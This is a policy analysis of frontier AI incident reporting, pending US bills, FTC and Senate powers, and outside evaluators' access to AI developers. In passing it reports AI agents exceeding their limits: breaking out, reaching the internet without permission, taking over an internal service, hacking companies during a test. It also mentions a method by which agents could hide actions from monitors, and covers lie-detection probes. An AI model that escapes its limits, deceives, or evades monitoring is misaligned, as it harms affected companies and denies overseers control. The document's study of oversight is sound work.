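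Clayton called the reporting process a priority on 17 October, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force was considering mandatory reports. Michael was still developing the process in November. According to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*, he described progress on national standards for these reports at a meeting on 12 November. The December meeting with the companies set dates for audits and controls, but there was still no sign of a finished reporting process.

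By then the administration had also changed its approach to penalties. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of Bloomberg's reporting, says officials at the November meeting urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for twelve months, and perhaps longer. The officials thought the old standards for taking action against companies might discourage companies from sharing important information. UA.News says the proposed protection is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, so it is unclear how much it would help AI developers.

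Companies seem to risk little under existing law if they don't report that an agent has broken out. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) found on 30 November that no federal law clearly required companies to report this. The main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is a poor substitute because prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and they may have nobody to charge if an agent acts on its own.

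The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement. The task force's founding memorandum focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force will also develop guidance on how prosecutors evaluate companies' compliance measures. Prosecutors could use that guidance to reward prompt reports, but it would matter only to companies already facing a case.

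### What the FTC and the Senate can compel

The FTC does not have to wait for Michael's process. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. When the commission suspects unfair or deceptive conduct, it can demand documents, written answers and testimony under oath, and ask a court to enforce those demands. Its investigations are normally confidential, so the public may learn little unless the commission brings or settles a case.

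The commission needs a theory of how a company deceived or harmed consumers, and an alarming test result that nobody outside the company noticed might not support one. Its investigators usually get involved after a complaint or news story.

However, section 6(b) of the FTC's founding statute lets the agency order companies to file annual or special reports even if it suspects none of them of an offence. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, about companion chatbots. It could probably order frontier developers to report each year on incidents in training and testing without waiting for Congress. Orders to ten or more companies need clearance from the White House budget office, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Annual reports would be too slow to stop an attack, but they would tell the government about events that companies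 had kept to themselves.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. OpenAI can legally refuse a senator's written request, but a Senate committee or subcommittee can subpoena documents and witnesses. If a company defies the subpoena, the Senate can ask a court to order compliance or refer the matter to the Justice Department. Knowingly giving false answers in a committee's investigation is a crime.

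Senators can publish what they learn and write better laws, but they cannot fine OpenAI or stop a test. They also need a reason to ask questions. Hawley had one because Hugging Face had noticed an intrusion and OpenAI had admitted that its own agents were responsible. Before the attack, he could hardly have asked about the 5 July takeover, since nobody outside OpenAI knew about it.

### The FRONTIER Act and other bills

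Several bills in the House of Representatives would make developers report before anyone asks.

| Bill | Introduced | Duties of developers | Role of the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 25 June 2026 | Report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days | The Commerce Department receives the reports and informs congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours |
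| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | Publish information about models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and undergo independent audits | Licenses the auditors and can revoke their licences |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down certain powerful systems | Can intervene in an emergency |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the most comprehensive of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its duties depend on a developer's size. The largest developers would face audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk.

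Companies would have to use government-licensed auditors. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this idea, describes a competitive market in which organisations develop their own methods and the government can revoke licences for poor work. Licensing would fill a gap in the Accord, under which any firm that calls itself independent might qualify. But if developers choose their auditors, competition could favour lenient ones, so much would depend on how readily officials revoked licences. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

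Obernolte and Trahan would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Developers would have one set of duties, but state officials would lose reports they receive now or expect from January. A weaker federal definition of an incident could also leave overseers with less information than before.

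Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsors the narrower AI Incident Reporting Act. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists what companies would report, including theft of a model's weights and attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. These incidents would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. If the takeover of OpenAI's internal service had fallen under this rule, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, during the attack on Hugging Face. A report on the forbidden internet access that staff noticed on 26 May would have been due on 2 June, early enough to be useful.

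Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would first decide which models are capable enough to cover, but officials could not easily designate a model they had never heard of. They would need something like the notices of planned training that Biden required to apply the rule to models that companies use only internally.

None of these bills has become law. In September the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped the committee would hold a hearing in November and thought the House might vote on a combined AI bill in December. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from late November, still described the federal requirements as proposals. These proposals, like the whistleblower bill, will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass them.

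### The arguments for voluntary and compulsory reports

Those who prefer voluntary reports argue that companies will tell the government more if they have less to fear. Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, wants policy to "maximize rapid disclosure, information sharing and collaborative remediation". Buie-Moltz (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that Laseter thinks the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because reporting them automatically led to punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. Clayton also wants a "candid and comprehensive" exchange that does not hold developers back.

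Google has emphasised the burden of disclosure, and in March 2025 it asked the administration to avoid "overbroad disclosure requirements" like those under discussion in Europe, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Hoefer adds a concern about lawsuits. An honest report explains which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want those facts.

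Supporters of mandatory reports argue that the government knows too little about frontier AI. Moran says his bill would ensure that officials have "the information needed to act quickly" when something goes wrong. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that the bill would provide a "reliable window" into models that are developing dangerous capabilities without dictating how companies innovate.

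OpenAI favours federal rules too. It argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes should settle how to govern frontier AI, and that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can match. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that the company has also endorsed compulsory independent audits. OpenAI would benefit from one national law in place of three state ones, but its point about expertise is sound. An official who knows which weapons a hostile state is trying to build can interpret a worrying test result differently from the engineer who produced it.

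Recent experience gives some support to both sides. Anthropic searched its own records and reported minor incidents that nobody else seems to have noticed, though no federal rule required it to. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Both companies signed the Accord. An overseer that depends on voluntary notice will therefore learn most about the most forthcoming companies.

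Product recalls offer a possible compromise. Chris Parker, another Darden professor, points out that companies sometimes find defects that customers and regulators cannot observe. American companies usually recall dangerous consumer products voluntarily, but the law requires them to notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a serious defect. Congress could similarly require a short early report of AI incidents, as Moran's bill does, restrict the report's use as evidence against the company, and punish deliberate silence. The Force's proposed limits on liability would protect companies without requiring reports or punishing silence. They might reassure a company already inclined to report, but they give little incentive to one that expects nobody to find out.

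## What outside evaluators may see and publish

A prompt, compulsory report is still the developer's own account. Outside evaluators can check it, but most work under agreements with the developer that limit what they can examine and publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators and let them report freely. After negotiations over the terms, the two companies reached considerably different agreements.

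### What each kind of access can check

Evaluators with the least access can only give the model questions or tasks and read its answers, but they can still find serious faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. They could not have learned from testing the product, however, whether OpenAI was monitoring the agents its own engineers used.

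Some evaluators can also read a model's chain of thought or examine its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between a question and its answer. Others see company records and talk to staff. When METR (2025) reviewed a trial risk report by Anthropic, the company shared internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

Outsiders cannot check some safety claims without company records. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 discussed the danger of models that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report's discussion of this danger relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research, and a survey of how employees used the models. Someone with access only to the model could not tell whether the survey supported the conclusion. *Review of the CB risk determination*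 similarly found that Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Claude Mythos 5.1 rested largely on subjective evidence, and its reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public data.

| What the evaluator can examine | A claim this can check | A claim this cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | The model refuses a given set of requests for help with biological weapons | The version employees use refuses them too |
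| Its reasoning and hidden layers | The model's written reasoning contained no plan to cheat on a given test | No agent cheated during training |
| Training records and logs | No agent reached the internet during a given training run | Managers did not know about an earlier warning |
| Staff and company procedures | The responsible committee approved a model before its release | The model has no dangerous ability that the company's tests missed |

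### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

If a company refuses to open its model, an auditor might be able to compensate with more data or computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by simulating the auditor with a small neural network, or "probe", that learned from labelled examples to detect a property of another model. They varied how much of that model the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was. They trained the probe 64 times for each combination, then looked for combinations that gave equally good results.

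The most useful resource depended on the task. In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a simple model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor mainly needs enough answers to measure it.

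In the second task, a dishonest developer passed off the model's answer to one query as its answer to another. A probe given only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting this, even with 1,400 queries per model. It did better when given the model's raw scores and hidden layers. An auditor who receives only final answers through the company may therefore be unable to tell whether they are genuine.

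The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. In 100 pairs of replies, each containing one lie, random guessing would identify about 50 of the lies. A probe trained on 3,000 conversations without access to any hidden layers would identify about 90. With access to one hidden layer, a probe would identify about 92 after training on only 100 conversations, a thirtieth as many, and about 98 after training on all 3,000.

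Each further layer added a point or less on average, so a company could withhold most of them without weakening this test much. Mistral's model was an exception, because deeper layers kept helping and extra data could replace them.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 99 to 67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure chooses an answer it would not normally give, two of the probes did no better than chance. More data often made these results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. A lie detector that works well in an audit could therefore miss a new kind of deception.

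The method requires researchers to know the right answers already, which a real auditor usually does not. In the lie-detection task, they knew which replies were lies because the benchmark they used instructed the models to deceive. Other methods might do better with the same resources, so the results are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve. On the other hand, the published charts show the best of the 64 attempts. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and none of the experiments varied access to logs, documents or staff. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the access that embedded evaluators want most, although Goyal and colleagues think their method could extend to it.

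### What a reader can conclude from an audit

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What a reader can conclude | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI | The findings about a particular system hold if the company's information is accurate | Most of what the company said about itself |
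| AAL-2 | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers | The auditor saw more non-public evidence, relied less on the company's statements and considered risks across the company | Whether the company hid something important |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The auditor took even less on trust | Serious deception, which only the highest level can rule out |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything important | Dangers that neither the company nor the auditor recognised |

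An audit's level reflects how confident readers can be in its findings, not how safe the company is. An AAL-4 audit could show with high confidence that a company's safeguards are dreadful. Audits also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. An audit of a coding model might lapse, for example, when engineers connect the model to new tools.

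Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models for developers. They know the practical difficulties, but their organisations would benefit if more companies commissioned audits.

### The promises of September and the negotiations of October

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings free of the company's editorial control. OpenAI agreed within days. In October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had been seeking much more control than Amodei's position would allow.

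| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in September | Evaluators can publish key findings "without editorial control" | Assessors have "editorial independence" |
| Reuters' account | Sought strict editorial control as late as 5 October; had softened its position with some evaluators by 8 October | Sought strict editorial control as late as 5 October |
| Reply to Reuters | This did not accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones | It was not seeking approval over the full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions |

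Reuters' sources were anonymous, but neither reply amounts to a full denial. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. New evaluators may well misunderstand what they see, but Anthropic could correct errors by commenting on drafts, without having the right to block publication. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind that AI companies already use with some evaluators. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

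In September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

The companies were also considering whether to have employees watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second rule would reduce the risk of leaks, but it could leave overseers with fewer qualified evaluators and make it harder to compare companies. A ban on individuals would do less damage than a ban on whole organisations. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so evidently neither insisted on excluding an organisation that works for a rival.

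More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter proposing minimum conditions for outside evaluation. They wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies and be protected from retaliation. On 14 October METR added proposals, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

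### The agreements that followed

Anthropic announced an agreement with METR the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

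Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR has the highest level of access. Anthropic said its partnerships with other evaluators, including Faculty, were at an early stage and gave more limited rights.

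Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to stationing bank examiners permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners answer to a regulator that the bank cannot send away, while METR is at Anthropic under an agreement that no law requires the company to renew.

OpenAI had already tried a more restricted arrangement. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them, and their computers could not leave the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only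 a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. Depending on the task, the evaluators can see model checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), source code, data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the responsible engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

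| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results on models used only internally |
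| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are fairly good on publication. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This restriction protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but also gives the company some control over evidence of its own decisions.

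These arrangements fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. As thezvi points out, the evaluators cannot use OpenAI's Slack, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, said he had seen outside evaluators bargaining for small improvements in access shortly before he left. He asked colleagues why the evaluators had to bargain after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

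### A government evaluator without a right of entry

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also depends on companies' consent. OpenAI describes its agreement with the institute as voluntary.

The British institute can see some models well before the public does. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it intended to launch. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists the British institute among OpenAI's assessors. From May 2025 the British institute also tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 every week, using tools that OpenAI does not release publicly. Regular testing lets a company fix a safeguard and have the same people attack it again.

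OpenAI includes outside assessors' findings in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, "where possible and relevant", according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI therefore decides which findings its own reports include. The UK AI Security Institute also publishes research and some test results itself. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

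Under a voluntary agreement, the institute cannot compel a company to provide a model, logs or more time, or to delay a release. It would also struggle to investigate an incident that the company preferred not to discuss. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a model but is not yet equipped to test the most advanced ones itself.

### Who selects, who pays, who sets the scope and who publishes

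Developers choose most of their evaluators, and will also hire the auditors that Illinois will require. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, for instance by holding none of its shares and taking none of its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Such conditions rule out obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator may still want to be invited back. Goodfire had a different possible conflict, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which counts in its favour.

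Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would make a deferential auditor less useful to a developer, though they would not let the public choose the auditor.

METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it model access and computing credits. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could withstand losing a developer's goodwill more easily than a firm that depends on fees. But it could hardly do the same work without access to developers' models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters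 that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

The scope of an evaluation can matter more than its funding. METR had wanted to survey misalignment broadly and analyze internal incidents, but it can choose its own priorities only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR might never see a problem that arose in another run, and in that case OpenAI would have nothing to redact. The agreed questions for the July investigation of the Hugging Face breach also left out OpenAI's response to the early warnings. A report should state what the evaluator asked to examine and what the company refused.

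Publication rights have improved since METR's first trials with GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that non-disclosure agreements covered that work and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. The four developers whose internal models METR covered in its 2026 joint report had no right to approve its publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a meaningful improvement but acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

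### The developers' case for secrecy

An evaluator who spends months inside a developer learns which training methods worked and which failed. That knowledge could save a competitor much time and money, even if the evaluator never copied a file. A confidentiality agreement is hard to enforce when the information is in someone's memory, and a court cannot undo the disclosure once a competitor has learned it. Much less access can also cause damage. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people who could only query a model worked out some of its characteristics, extracted training data or trained an imitation.

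Security is an equally serious concern, because each evaluator's account may give a thief another way in. In *Updates*, METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A small nonprofit that holds several developers' secrets is still an attractive target, although METR says in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that it has security tests and audits at least once a year and takes advice from outside experts.

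Outside tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during tests by two outside partners. Published findings may help attackers too. For example, METR and Redwood found a method that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors.

These are good reasons to control who enters, where evaluators work and which technical details they publish, but weaker reasons to let a company approve an evaluator's conclusions. An evaluator can usually say that a safeguard failed without explaining how to defeat it.

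### Redactions, notices and full reports

A company can protect most secrets by agreeing in advance on a short list of things it may redact. But some of those secrets matter to safety. Anthropic's list includes model architecture, and the proposal that Balesni helped draft at OpenAI concerned designs that hide a model's reasoning. An evaluator who could not discuss the design might report that the reasoning had become harder to read but be unable to explain why. The list could make an exception for facts that readers need to understand a serious risk, stated as generally as possible.

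Readers should at least know when a company has removed something, so that they can treat the affected conclusion with caution. They cannot judge whether the removal was fair, but someone who has seen the full text can help. In its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) compared the public version with the unredacted original and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. Such a review helps only if the evaluator is free to call a redaction unjustified, as METR now is at Anthropic. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR could not disclose the redactions independently.

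Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Directors have a strong claim to it because they have a duty to protect the company's secrets and can order changes. The evaluator should send it to them directly, since managers could otherwise summarize a long report, such as the 61-page one on OpenAI's monitors, in one reassuring slide. But directors may also prefer to keep an embarrassing finding private.

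A regulator has less reason to protect the company's reputation and can compare reports from several developers. It should also be able to decide disputes over redactions. At present, METR can publicly object to Anthropic's redactions, but only Anthropic can reverse them.
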